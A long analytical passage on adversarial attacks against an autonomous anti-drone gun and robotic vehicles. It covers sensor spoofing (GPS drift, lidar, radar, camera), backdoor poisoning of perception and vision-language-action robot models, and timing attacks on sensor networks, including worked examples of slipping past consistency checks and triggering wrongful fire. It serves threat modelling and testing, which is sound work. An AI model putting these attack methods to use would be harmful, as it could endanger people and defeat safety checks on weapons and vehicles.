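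Xie and colleagues later field-tested their umbrellas against three consumer drones whose software they had never seen, with ten flights for each drone. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in six flights. In three of those it came within 6 metres, and it never crashed. Two lighter drones, which follow at about 2 metres, hit the umbrella or came within its holder's reach, the DJI Neo in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. With so few flights, a result of six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths. But the tests used real drones in flight, and the team shot one down with a net.

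Only one of the umbrellas worked on these products. It came from the simpler procedure, without the simulated approach, and its pattern looks roughly like a standing person. The more refined umbrella had performed well against known models but transferred poorly between tracking models. As in the sign-recognition results, detailed patterns depend on the model they came from. A pattern that resembles the real thing depends less on the model, and there is little difference between such a patch and a decoy.

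The RAND results and the drone flights are compatible, because the Jeep disappeared into the distance while the drones were a few metres from the umbrella. A pattern's effect depends on how many pixels it covers, which can be estimated for the gun with the formula $Fs/d$. Suppose the gun's camera has a long lens with a focal length of 55,000 pixels, an invented figure that gives a view about 2 degrees wide. A hostile drone 30 centimetres across then spans about 16 pixels at the 1 km line. That leaves almost no room for an intricate pattern, and a drone shaped like a bird would probably do better. A panel 2 metres wide on a helicopter's side spans 110 pixels at the same distance and over 360 at 300 metres, which is more than enough for a patch to register.

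Distance therefore protects the gun fairly well against a small drone carrying a patch, but very little against a helicopter with one. The attacker's difficulty with the helicopter is attaching the patch unnoticed, so preventing the attack is as much a job for the guards on the flight line as for the people who train the model.

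## False signals sent to sensors

An attacker who cannot get close enough to a helicopter to attach a patch may still be able to send false signals to the sensors that observe it. Every sensor takes in energy, such as radio waves, light or vibration, and an attacker can produce all of these. Unlike a patch, signals leave no object for an investigator to find.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming covers a real signal with noise, while spoofing supplies a false one. Jamming the gun's friendly-identification radio can cause an unintended engagement, because the decision logic treats silence as hostile. Spoofing the radio causes a missed target instead.

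If the gun instead held fire whenever it lost the friendly signal, the same jammer would let hostile drones pass. Missing data is easy to notice, so the designer can at least choose the response in advance. But false data that looks normal triggers no fallback unless something else contradicts it.

An opponent can also jam a drone as the first step in taking it over. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025) describe jamming that breaks the pairing between a drone and its controller. The attacker then connects his own controller, and the owner loses effective control.

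*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones, describes most of the routes in this table.

| Sensor | What it measures | What a false signal can make it report | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Arrival times of radio signals from satellites | A wrong position or time | Radio range and a programmable transmitter |
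| Lidar | Return time of laser pulses | False objects, missing objects or a wrong position for the vehicle itself | Line of sight and a precisely timed laser, or an electromagnetic source within a few metres |
| Radar | Delay and frequency of radio echoes | False or missing objects; wrong distance, speed or angle | Radio range and an estimate of the radar's waveform |
| Camera | Brightness and colour across an image | Blur, stripes, or shapes that are not there | Line of sight for lasers and projectors; a short distance for sound or electromagnetic interference |
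| Inertial sensors | Acceleration and rotation | Movement that has not happened | A short distance, careful aim and a sound or electromagnetic source that suits the sensor |

### Satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals sent from about 20,000 km away. For satellite $i$ at the known position $s_i$, it measures

$$\rho_i=\lVert p-s_i\rVert+c\,\delta$$

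where $p$ is the receiver's position, $\delta$ is its clock error and $c$ is the speed of light. Four satellites give four equations for four unknowns, three coordinates and the clock error. A spoofer sends signals whose arrival times fit some other position $p'$. The receiver then solves the equations correctly and gets the wrong answer. A timing change of one microsecond corresponds to 300 metres.

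Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, and Shrestha and colleagues explain that a receiver will accept a false signal that is only slightly stronger than the real one. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the signal from an attacker's transmitter 1 km away is 400 million times stronger at the receiver than one sent with the same power from a satellite 20,000 km away. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to forge, although a jammer can still overpower them.

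Steering a satellite receiver smoothly is harder than overpowering it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that the forged signals must match the real ones in frequency, phase and timing, and that even then an attacker can often place the false position only to within metres. Most autonomous vehicles also compare the satellite position with readings from other sensors, so a sudden jump stands out. An attacker therefore starts with a small error and lets it grow.

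In an invented example, the base adds a second gun on a truck that patrols the perimeter. The radar measures where objects are relative to the truck, and the software adds the truck's own position to place them on a map. The map includes a permitted engagement zone, and the gun may not fire outside it. The helicopters' approach path runs 150 metres west of the zone's western edge.

Once a second, the truck's software predicts its position from inertial sensors and compares the prediction with the satellite fix. It rejects any fix more than 5 metres away from the prediction. Otherwise it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the fix. If the false position drifts at $v$ metres per second and the inertial prediction is otherwise perfect, the gap $r_k$ at the $k$-th fix follows

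$$r_{k+1}=0.9\,r_k+v,\qquad r_k=10v\,(1-0.9^{k})$$

The gap never exceeds $10v$, so everything depends on the speed of the drift.

- A sudden jump of 180 metres fails the check at once.
- A drift of 1 metre per second fails at the seventh fix, when the truck's estimate is less than 2 metres wrong.
- A drift of 0.2 metres per second never fails, because the gap levels off at 2 metres.

Suppose the crew also checks the truck's position against a surveyed landmark every 15 minutes. If a slow drift starts just after one check, then by the next check the false position has moved 180 metres and the estimate about 178. If the drift is eastward, every object appears on the map 178 metres east of its true place. On the ground, the western edge of the permitted zone has in effect moved 178 metres west, which puts the approach path 28 metres inside the zone.

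The gun would still aim correctly, since the radar measures direction from the truck. Before the gun fired on a helicopter, the system would still have to score the helicopter as a drone, and the helicopter would have to fail to reply. The attack removes one safeguard without causing an engagement, so a test that looks only for wrong shots would miss it. The original gun is safe from this attack if an engineer surveyed the position of its mast and entered it by hand.

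The hard part for the attacker is keeping the signal on the truck for 15 minutes. Zhang, Luo and colleagues call continuous spoofing the main bottleneck for such attacks.

### Navigation interference in practice

Records of real interference often show what an aircraft did but not why. In April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back because GPS interference prevented their approach, and the airline suspended the route for about a month. The disruption is certain, but Estonian officials blamed Russia for it, and that claim is harder to check from outside. The crews knew they lacked a usable position, and turning back was the desired response to a missing signal. Elsewhere that year, airline crews around the eastern Mediterranean and the Black Sea reported spoofing, with instruments that showed the aircraft in the wrong place.

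The cause is harder to establish in wartime cases. In 2024 Ukraine said that its false navigation signals were sending Russian Shahed attack drones off course, and some did fly into Belarus. It is unclear how many did so because of spoofing, since drones also stray because of faults. In September 2025 around twenty Russian drones entered Poland. Belarus's military said that electronic interference had sent drones astray, while the Polish government considered the incursion deliberate.

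Older cases have the same weakness. Shrestha and colleagues write that an attacker forced down an American RQ-170 surveillance drone by jamming and spoofing its GPS. That claim came from Iran, which captured the drone in 2011, and the United States never confirmed it. Shrestha and colleagues also cite an S-100 drone that crashed into its control vehicle in South Korea in 2012, killing one person and injuring two. The South Korean military was reportedly investigating whether North Korean interference could have caused the crash, which does not establish that it did.

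An assessor can safely conclude that opponents use interference widely, but cannot work out a success rate from these events, because nobody outside the militaries involved knows how many attempts failed. A diverted attack drone is still armed, so spoofing it may only move the danger to people living under its new path.

### Lidar

Lidar emits laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that returns after time $t$ has hit something at distance $d=ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. By firing a laser into the sensor at the right moment, an attacker can create a false point at a chosen distance. The attacker can create enough false points to imitate an object, or overwrite genuine returns to hide a real one. The gun has no lidar, but many ground robots use it to detect obstacles and find their own position.

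A vehicle's estimate of its own position has proved easy to disturb. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an outdoor attack on a ground vehicle that located itself by matching successive lidar scans. The attack shifted the vehicle's estimated position by several metres, using a device that can follow a moving target at up to 50 metres. Adding false points worked better than removing real ones in simulation, but removal worked better in the physical test, where the team could inject points into only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 layers.

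A year later, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reported nearly 100% success against three localisation algorithms on a rig that combined lidar with an inertial sensor. The attack was meant to push the estimated path away from the one computed without it. The researchers recorded the rig's data and analysed the estimated paths. Their results are strong evidence of a false position, but they do not show how a robot acting on that position would have moved.

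*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes a way to disturb lidar with electromagnetic interference, which needs less careful aim than a laser. The attackers hid their own car from the victim's detection software in 436 of 500 frames (87.2%) while the distance between the cars changed, and in 167 of 200 (83.5%) while the angle changed. The victim drove at less than 10 km/h, and the attacker had to be within 4 metres.

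Each trial supplied 100 frames, so the 500 frames came from only five trials. As with patches, the attack's failures also matter, because at a typical ten scans a second, a detector that finds the car in 13% of frames finds it about once a second.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tried to remove objects from the view of a complete vehicle running the open driving software Autoware. They used a system that automatically finds, tracks and aims at a moving lidar. For safety, they kept to 5 km/h and worked at night on a private road. They also designed a removal attack meant to work against newer lidars that mark their own pulses to reject foreign ones.

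All four of these physical tests used lidars from Velodyne's VLP series. Their success rates are a reason to test other lidars, but they do not predict how those lidars will perform.

### Radar

Many short-range radars transmit a chirp, a tone whose frequency rises at a steady rate $S$. An echo from distance $R$ returns after $2R/c$ seconds, by which time the transmitted tone has risen by

$$f=\frac{2SR}{c}$$

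The radar calculates distance from the frequency difference between the chirp it transmits and the echo it receives. If an attacker sends back an imitation of the chirp with an extra delay $\Delta$, the object appears $c\Delta/2$ farther away than the attacker's transmitter. Imitating a drone that approaches at 20 metres per second is harder, because the attacker has to shorten the delay steadily and add the Doppler shift that matches that speed. Otherwise the object's measured speed does not match the rate at which its distance changes.

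An attacker who doesn't know the waveform can observe the radar and estimate the chirp's length and slope, according to Zhang, Luo and colleagues. Hiding a real object requires enough power to saturate the receiver, and faking an angle requires precise control. There is less evidence on radar than on cameras and lidar. In *SoK*, a separate review of 48 studies on self-driving cars, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) call attacks on radar largely underexplored, so the shortage of published attacks doesn't show that radar is safe.

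A false radar echo alone cannot make the gun fire, because the camera turns towards it and shows only empty sky. But false echoes can still let a real drone through, even when the camera is working correctly, because it can look at only one object at a time. If the camera spends two seconds on each of 20 false tracks, it may not reach a real drone for 40 seconds, and the drone may cover 800 metres in that time.

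### Cameras and inertial sensors

Attackers can use light to send false signals to a camera. Lasers can make software misread a traffic light, and projectors can throw a pattern onto a road or a vehicle. Infrared light is attractive because people cannot see it, but Khan and colleagues point out that car cameras filter out most light beyond about 700 nanometres, so an invisible beam needs far more power.

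Inertial sensors contain microscopic parts that shift when the sensor accelerates or rotates. Sound at the right frequency makes these parts resonate, and the sensor registers motion that isn't happening. A drone uses these readings to stay level, and PX4, a common flight-control program, corrects the drone's balance about 400 times a second. An attack would therefore probably make the drone wobble or crash rather than fly it to a place the attacker has chosen. The attacker also has to be close and well aligned, and casing or background noise can interfere with the attack. Some flight controllers carry several inertial sensors that resonate at different frequencies.

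Sound can also blur a camera's pictures by disturbing the motion sensors in its image stabiliser. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated this attack and two others to see how they affect a whole driving system. The electromagnetic attack put coloured stripes across the images. The digital attack changed pixels slightly so that object detectors would find objects that were not there. This would require access to the image data, so strictly it is a cyberattack.

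The team ran two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on one simulated route of 1,130 metres with dense traffic. Only the cameras came under attack. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, $R$, multiplied by a penalty for each violation:

$$\text{score}=R\times\prod_j p_j$$

Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, for instance, and running a red light by 0.7. A perfect drive scores 100.

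| Attack on the cameras | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.13 | 1.47 |
| Blur in every 4th frame | 18 | 26.13 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Severe stripes in every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
| Severe stripes in every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |
| Severe stripes in every 11th frame | 21.6 | 100 |

Driving got worse with more blur, and Transfuser had 11 collisions when every frame was blurred. Interfuser scored low without an attack because it drove too cautiously and ran out of time.

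The stripes had erratic effects. Transfuser drove perfectly with stripes in every fourth frame and badly with fewer of them, and Interfuser sometimes did better under attack than without one. The digital attack was also erratic. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the disturbance covers something important. Chance seems at least as likely, because the scores seem to come from single runs. A score of 36 is exactly what remains of 100 after two vehicle collisions ($0.6^2$), and 21.6 is what remains after three. The team acknowledges that the simulator has some randomness. The experiment establishes that sustained blur is disastrous for these models, but it can't show which of the other two attacks is worse.

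The same team built a detector that looks for disagreement between overlapping cameras and between successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. But the team had trained it on the same three attacks and assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector.

### How an error travels through a system

A false reading matters only if the software that processes the sensor's data doesn't filter it out. Zhang, Luo and colleagues therefore drew each attack as a chain from the false signal, through errors in successive parts of the vehicle, to a physical result such as a collision. Each step in the chain depends on a condition; for example, an error may have to persist over several frames or appear close to the vehicle.

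One example is a ghost car created by lidar spoofing. A ghost directly in front of the victim vehicle would make it brake hard, but objects closer than about 5 metres are difficult to fake because a real one would return so many points. The attacker can instead place a moving ghost farther away. The tracking software builds a track from it, the prediction software extends the track into the victim's path, and the planner brakes.

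Other software in a driving system can stop errors caused by false sensor signals. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, smooths the paths of objects and may not predict any movement for an object that is barely moving. An attack that relies on a false prediction that a parked car will move would then fail, even if it had worked on a simpler research system.

The team also altered recorded driving data to try out three new chains, without any transmitter or real vehicle.

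- Flipping a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker discard the car's history, which left the system with no prediction of where it would go.
- A one-second delay in the lidar data made a combined camera and lidar detector miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead.
- An error of less than 1 metre in the vehicle's own position led the software to predict that another car would accelerate towards it.

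An assessor is most likely to forget the delay, because every reading was accurate when the sensor took it. If the gun's radar data arrived a second late, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would be 20 metres from its reported position.

### When combining sensors helps

Engineers usually answer the weaknesses of one sensor by adding another. How much this helps depends on the rule that combines them. Suppose a system accepts an object as real when at least $k$ of its $n$ sensors detect it. An attacker who wants to create a false object must fool $k$ sensors. An attacker who wants to hide a real one must leave fewer than $k$ sensors detecting it, so he must fool

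$$n-k+1$$

of them. The two numbers always add up to $n+1$. If a system has two sensors and both must agree, a false object requires two successful attacks but hiding a real one requires only one. If either sensor is enough, the reverse holds. Three sensors with a majority vote force the attacker to fool two in either case. Changing $k$ only shifts protection from one kind of error to the other.

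Positions usually come from a weighted average, in which more precise sensors count for more:

$$\hat{x}=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of sensor $i$. An error $e$ in sensor $i$ moves the estimate by $w_i e$. If satellite navigation has a typical error of 1 metre and lidar has one of 0.2 metres, the satellite position gets a weight of about 4%, and a false shift of 10 metres moves the estimate by less than 40 centimetres. If the vehicle then enters an open field, where lidar has few landmarks and its typical error grows to 3 metres, the weight of the satellite position rises to 90%, and the same attack moves the estimate by 9 metres. An attacker can wait for such a moment. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite work in which GPS spoofing at well-chosen times drove a combined positioning system off the road.

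These rules describe late fusion, in which each sensor's software produces its own result before the system compares the results. In early fusion, a model receives lower-level data from several sensors and learns how to combine them. It may then have no explicit step that flags a disagreement, and a second sensor is little use as a check if the model has learned to rely on the first. Transfuser blends camera and lidar data in this way, and it had its 11 collisions even though its lidar data was accurate throughout the blur attack.

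There is little evidence on how often combined sensors withstand attacks. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning that Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined, researchers had tested only four against combined sensors. Khan and colleagues found that seven of 48 studies attacked combined sensors, most of them by manipulating a single type of sensor, and that only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests. They also criticize researchers who break one sensor for often recommending others without testing whether adding them would stop the attack. Many published success rates may therefore be too high for a vehicle with several sensors, but much of the confidence in such vehicles is also untested.

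Khan and colleagues tried to show that coordinated signals could fool a system that combines camera and lidar data. They pasted a pedestrian into a camera image, added matching points to the lidar data, and obtained a detection with a confidence score of 0.74. A real car in the same scene scored 0.43. They inserted everything digitally, so the result applies to real attacks only if an attacker could produce both signals and align them to within a few hundredths of a second. A more basic problem is that they call the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model but elsewhere in the paper list it among programs that work from lidar points. If it ignored the camera image, the false lidar points alone produced the detection. Coordinated attacks remain plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for them.

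The gun's rule for firing appears strict, since the radar, the camera and the friendly-identification check must all indicate a hostile drone. To make it fire at an empty sky, an attacker has to fake both a radar echo and a camera image. When a friendly drone is in the air, the echo and image are real, so the attacker only has to jam the radio used for identification to make the gun fire at it.

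## Cyberattacks that change the model or what it receives

The attacks described so far reach the gun from outside, through its camera, radar or radio. An intruder with access to the gun's computers, or to those of the company that built it, is not limited by distance, weather or line of sight.

### What an intruder gains

A printed pattern covers only part of the picture, and light and angle distort it. An intruder who can alter the camera's images before they reach the model can set every pixel exactly. He can also copy the model and try ten thousand attacks on the copy without anyone at the base noticing, whereas the group at the fence risks discovery with each attempt. Since guns of the same type run the same software, an attack he develops for one should work on all.

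The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, considers cyber access the most likely source of risk to systems that use AI. It also finds that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's deployed systems, because of their existing protections. These positions are easier to reconcile if most intruders would use simpler methods, since someone who can already rewrite the gun's firing rules has little need to compute a pixel pattern. Attacks on the model matter most when the intruder has less access, for instance only to a supplier.

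### Training data and ready-made models

Manufacturers often buy training images or start from a model that someone else has published. An attacker who alters either can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a chosen trigger appears. The foreign intelligence service in the gun's threat model could, for example, add pictures of bright orange drones labelled "bird" to a supplier's collection. Leaving aside how much each part counts, training then minimises

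$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x',t)\sim D_p}\big[L(f_\theta(x'),t)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_c$ for the clean examples with their true labels $y$, and $D_p$ for the poisoned examples with the attacker's label $t$. The two goals barely conflict, because only the poisoned examples contain the trigger.

An ordinary accuracy test measures only the first term. If the model otherwise behaves normally and a share $q$ of the test images contains the trigger, the backdoor can lower the measured accuracy by at most $q$. An attacker will choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to include, so $q$ is probably zero.

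Backdoors also weaken the protection that distance gives the gun. A patch has to exploit details the model already responds to, and a small drone at 1 km spans only about 16 pixels. An attacker who poisons the training data can choose a trigger that is still visible at that size, such as the drone's overall colour.

Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) retrained an open model so that an upside-down cup in the scene would make a robot arm fail. On one set of simulated tasks, the arm failed every time the upside-down cup was present. Without it, the arm succeeded 97.8% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the original model. With the cup upright or on its side, the arm failed about one time in ten. On a harder set, the arm failed 64% of the time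 with the upside-down cup and 17% of the time without it.

In these runs the attack added a small constant error to each movement, so the arm narrowly missed its target and looked merely clumsy. A filter that rejected movements ending more than 10 cm from the target still let 82% of the attacks succeed. The same filter cut the success rate of a cruder attack, which froze the arm in one pose, from 100% to 18%.

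An and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes the altered model as an improved version for others to build on. A manufacturer that trains this model further on its own clean data might not erase the backdoor. After 10,000 steps of such training, the cruder attack's success rate fell from 100% to 68% on one set of tasks and from 73% to 56% on another.

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attempted a harder attack, making a robot arm carry out a different task of the attacker's choosing. They poisoned 4% of the training demonstrations, using a particular object together with a code word as the trigger. The arm performed the attacker's task in 58% of simulated runs, averaged over three models, and in 50% of physical runs. Without the trigger, the physical arm completed its ordinary task only 60% of the time. The physical test is good evidence that the backdoor works on hardware,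 but without a matching figure for an unpoisoned model, it is poor evidence that the backdoor would go unnoticed.

Attacks can also succeed far less often on hardware than in simulation. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested an earlier backdoor that makes the gripper open, and its success rate fell from 94% in simulation to 20% on the physical arm. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) claims that poisoning 1% of the data is enough to take over a robot's whole path.

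Backdoors can affect perception models too. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) digitally added a reflective plate to cars in 15% of a lidar training set and changed the labels so that models would learn to draw the boxes around these cars too small. That share of the data would be a lot for an outsider to alter unnoticed. They then recorded about 500 samples of a real vehicle carrying a plate disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign. On average, three lidar models drew boxes about 93% too small. The paper calls this figure an attack success rate, but it measures how much the boxes shrank rather than how often the attack worked. In a separate test meant to make cars vanish, 95% of the boxes disappeared.

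A model that combined lidar with camera images was no safer, even though the attackers had not altered the camera images in its training data. The test used digitally poisoned data and a physical sign, but the model's output did not control a vehicle. Similar-looking paper signs had about half the effect of the reflective one. Drivers with such signs might therefore partly trigger the backdoor by accident, which would give the manufacturer a chance to notice it.

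*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports that a traffic cone consistently triggered lane-detection errors in four real driving scenes. *BadDet+* (2026), however, cites evidence that models trained on synthetic triggers respond less reliably to physical ones, and reports that existing attacks still failed in some cases after a large increase in the share of poisoned data. Physical triggers can work, but an attacker who cannot test the finished model runs a considerable risk that the attack will fail.

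Inspecting the training data does not always reveal a backdoor. *Mirage* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on lidar detectors that leaves every training label correct. Triggers can also be non-visual, as in *StepTrigger* (2026), where a backdoor in walking robots responds to a state of physical contact. The National Academies consider it intractable to test for every possible trigger.

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes an attack that testers are even less likely to discover by accident. It requires the robot to start in a particular pose and the image to contain an imperceptible change, and the attacker trains the model to behave normally when only one of these is present. If each appears by chance in one test in 1,000 and the two are unrelated, both will appear together in one test in a million on average.

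An attacker can also edit the weights of a finished model. *TrustVLA* (2026) includes this possibility in its threat model, in which the user installs a published robot model without access to its training data. The toy model with the score $\sum_i w_i x_i$ shows how such tampering can stay hidden. If the attacker changes each weight by $\Delta w_i$, an image's score changes by

$$\sum_i \Delta w_i x_i$$

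This sum is zero for any image in which every altered weight multiplies a zero. An attacker who changes only weights that ordinary images do not use therefore does not reduce accuracy on those images, while careless tampering causes errors everywhere. Both kinds of tampering change the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from its entire contents, so comparing the installed file's fingerprint with the approved file's reveals the change. This check does not detect poisoned training, because the approved file already contains the backdoor.

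### Updates and mission data

An update can fix a fault in every gun at once, so an attacker who tampers with the update can also compromise every gun that installs it. Shrestha and colleagues describe how an attacker can obtain a drone's official firmware (its built-in software), modify it and reinstall it to take complete control of the drone. If the drone accepts only digitally signed updates, the attacker must steal the signing key or alter the software before the manufacturer signs it.

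If 40 bases install the same bad update, all their guns can fail together the first time someone exploits it, so a second gun of the same type would not work as a backup.

An update can compromise a model without replacing all of it. In their survey of robot safety, Li and colleagues describe poisoned adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a language model. The backdoor in these adapters affected the commands that the robot received in response to an operator's written request.

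An opponent can corrupt a model through retraining without breaking into any system. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the model on images collected from the bases and keeps the gun's own labels without checking them. An opponent can fly bird-shaped drones past the fence for months, and every one that the gun labels "bird" becomes a training example with the wrong label. The next version of the model will be more likely to make the same mistake. This is environmental manipulation, although it changes the model as a cyberattack would. According to the National Academies, keeping training data away from operational networks makes such attacks harder, but it also makes it harder to update a model quickly when conditions change.

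The gun also needs data that the model never uses, such as the list of valid friendly codes and, for the gun on the truck, the map of the permitted engagement zone. Shrestha and colleagues list altered flight paths and disabled no-fly zones among the possible results of attacks on drone databases. Deleting a friendly drone's code from the gun's list would have the same effect as jamming the drone's radio.

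### The network between sensor and model

An intruder on the internal network can change sensor data before they reach the model, or change only their timing. In the earlier example, the radar data arrived a second late by accident, and the software could detect the delay if the messages carried accurate timestamps. An attacker can also falsify the timestamps to hide the delay.

Software that combines a camera with lidar has to decide which messages belong together. It commonly pairs a camera image with a lidar scan if their timestamps $t_C$ and $t_L$ are close enough:

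$$|t_C-t_L|\le\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance. What matters for safety is the gap $|u_C-u_L|$ between the times when the sensors actually recorded the scene. With accurate clocks the two gaps are almost equal. If an attacker puts a new timestamp on an old scan, the first gap stays small while the second grows.

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, used recorded driving data to measure the effect of delayed sensor data. One model's detection score for cars fell from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100 when the lidar data came one frame late. Another model's score fell from 88.8 to 30.5 with the same delay, and to 9.6 when the camera data was late as well.

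Part of the first collapse may come from how the score works. At ten scans a second, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second moves 1 metre between scans, so the objects around it appear about a metre out of place. If the box around a 4-metre car is 1 metre off along its length, the overlap is 3 of the 5 metres the two boxes cover together, or 60%. The usual threshold for cars on that data set is 70%, so such a box counts as a complete miss. Many of the "missed" cars may therefore have been detected in slightly the wrong place.

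An accuracy score can also stay high when sensor data arrives late. In a test of tracking software, random delays of up to five frames in both sensors reduced the accuracy score by 60.5%. Delaying both sensors equally by five frames reduced it by only 1.4%, presumably because the two streams still matched. The vehicle would still have been acting on data that was half a second old.

Shahriar and colleagues carried out one version of the attack on a bench of four small computers that replayed recorded data. One computer took over as the network's master clock and repeatedly set the time back, which led the software to pair images and scans from different moments. In a separate simulation of a complete driving system, they sent old lidar scans again with new timestamps. In one run, the simulated car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that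 had already passed. They did not test the attack on a physical vehicle.

An intruder could exploit the gun's two-second wait for a friendly reply. Suppose the intruder holds back a friendly drone's replies until just over two seconds after the drone crosses the 1 km line. The countdown has already started when the replies arrive. The rules check for a reply only before the countdown, so the gun still fires unless the operator presses stop. Every reply in the log is genuine, so an investigator would find the cause only if the log also recorded when each one arrived.

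### Links to operators and remote computers

Some vehicles send their camera images to a remote computer because they cannot carry enough processing power. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) built a small version of such a system. A robot car sent images to a workstation, which detected signs and vehicles and sent back speed and steering commands.

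In the first experiment, they altered the images digitally on the workstation, with full knowledge of the detection model, and changed no pixel by more than about 4% of the brightness range. An attack that refined its changes over ten steps lowered precision (the share of detections that were correct) from 0.73 to 0.22 and recall (the share of real objects that the model found) from 0.68 to 0.15. A simpler one-step attack left precision at 0.38 and recall at 0.46. These figures come from a set of test images, and the paper gives no results for how the car drove when its images were altered.

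In the other experiment, the researchers left the images unaltered and disturbed the connection while the physical car drove around a track with three stop signs. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the car stopped at all three signs. With 150 or 250 milliseconds, it stopped at none. When 2% or 5% of the data packets were lost, it stopped only at the first sign. At 0.5% loss, the car missed the third sign according to the paper's results table, but stopped at all three according to its text. The paper doesn't report the number of runs, so the apparent threshold between 100 and 150 milliseconds could be partly chance. Still, the experiment shows that a disturbed connection alone can make a car miss stop signs, even if the detection model is working correctly.

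How much delay is safe depends on the task. A hostile drone flies 5 metres during a 250-millisecond delay, which would hardly affect the decision to fire but could ruin the gun's aim if a remote computer supplied the target's position. An intruder on the operator's link could also falsify the display or block the stop command, which is directly relevant to loss of effective control.

### What each attack leaves behind

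| Failure | Behaviour | Evidence in the records | Ordinary test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from training | Normal until the trigger appears | Genuine image, wrong label; model file matches the approved one | Little or no change |
| Altered weights | Errors on a trigger, or everywhere if the tampering is careless | Model file differs from the approved one | Unchanged or lower |
| Changed sensor data | Errors start and stop with the intrusion | Model's input differs from the camera's own recording | Unchanged, if testers supply clean images |
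| Delayed or replaced messages | Late reactions; objects appear where they used to be | Repeated data, gaps, or arrival times that do not fit the timestamps | Unchanged, if testers use correctly timed data |
| False target list or map | Correct recognition, wrong decision | Stored list or map differs from the one issued | Unchanged |

After an incident, an investigator can feed the camera's own recording into a copy of the gun's model. If the wrong label appears again, the cause is in the model or the scene. If the label is correct, something probably changed the data on the way to the model. If the cause is a backdoor, the investigator still has to work out which feature of the image triggered it, and without a second example the error may look like an ordinary mistake.

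This depends on records that the intruder could not edit. If the gun keeps its only log on the computer the intruder controls, a clean log is weak evidence that no intrusion occurred.

### Intrusion combined with an altered scene

A stolen model can make a printed pattern much more dangerous. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the refined umbrellas worked well only against tracking models the researchers knew. An attacker could overcome this limit by stealing a copy of the right model. He could do so months in advance and need no network access on the day of the attack, so even perfect network monitoring that day would not detect him.

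The National Academies qualify their doubts about such attacks by noting that an attack developed on a substitute model can also work on the real one. They recommend research on adversaries who first try to breach the cyber defences and then use adversarial attacks. Their doubts seem reasonable for a small group without access to the system, but much less so for an intelligence service that has a year to prepare and needs to succeed only once.

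An intrusion can also remove the one safeguard that an altered scene cannot defeat. Suppose a patch makes the model score a helicopter above 0.9 as a drone. The gun still holds fire because the helicopter's transponder replies. If an intruder can delay those replies but cannot alter the model, the gun also holds fire, because the model still classifies the helicopter correctly. If both happen at once, the countdown starts. If one team tests only patches and another tests only the network, neither will find this failure.

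There are few measurements of such combinations. Al Islam and El-Wakeel conclude that altered images and a poor connection worsen each other's effects, but they give no figures for the two together. Backdoors with physical triggers, such as the sign that Chaturvedi and colleagues put on a car, provide better evidence because they combine tampered data with an altered scene.

### Recorded intrusions

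Few intrusions into military drones are known, and none closely resembles these experiments. In 2009 American officials acknowledged that militants in Iraq had intercepted unencrypted video from Predator drones, but this did not change what the drones or their crews received. Iran says it captured the RQ-170 using false navigation signals. Even if that is true, it would not be tampering with the drone's software.

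The clearest case is a virus that infected computers for Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in 2011. According to Shrestha and colleagues, it recorded pilots' keystrokes, spread on removable drives and survived repeated attempts to remove it. The Air Force disputed part of this at the time, calling the virus a nuisance that stole log-in details and did not affect flight operations. No public information suggests that it altered a mission.

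There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a poisoned or backdoored model in a fielded weapon. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because an unused backdoor causes no incidents. The infection at Creech is also a reason not to rely too heavily on existing protections, since the virus crossed between public and classified networks on a removable drive.

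## How to test a system against adversarial inputs

Testers will find a combined failure, such as the patch with the delayed reply, only if the test plan includes that combination. Testing therefore starts with a written threat model. It then moves from cheap trials of the gun's model alone to expensive trials of the whole gun, and the results of each stage help decide what to try in the next.

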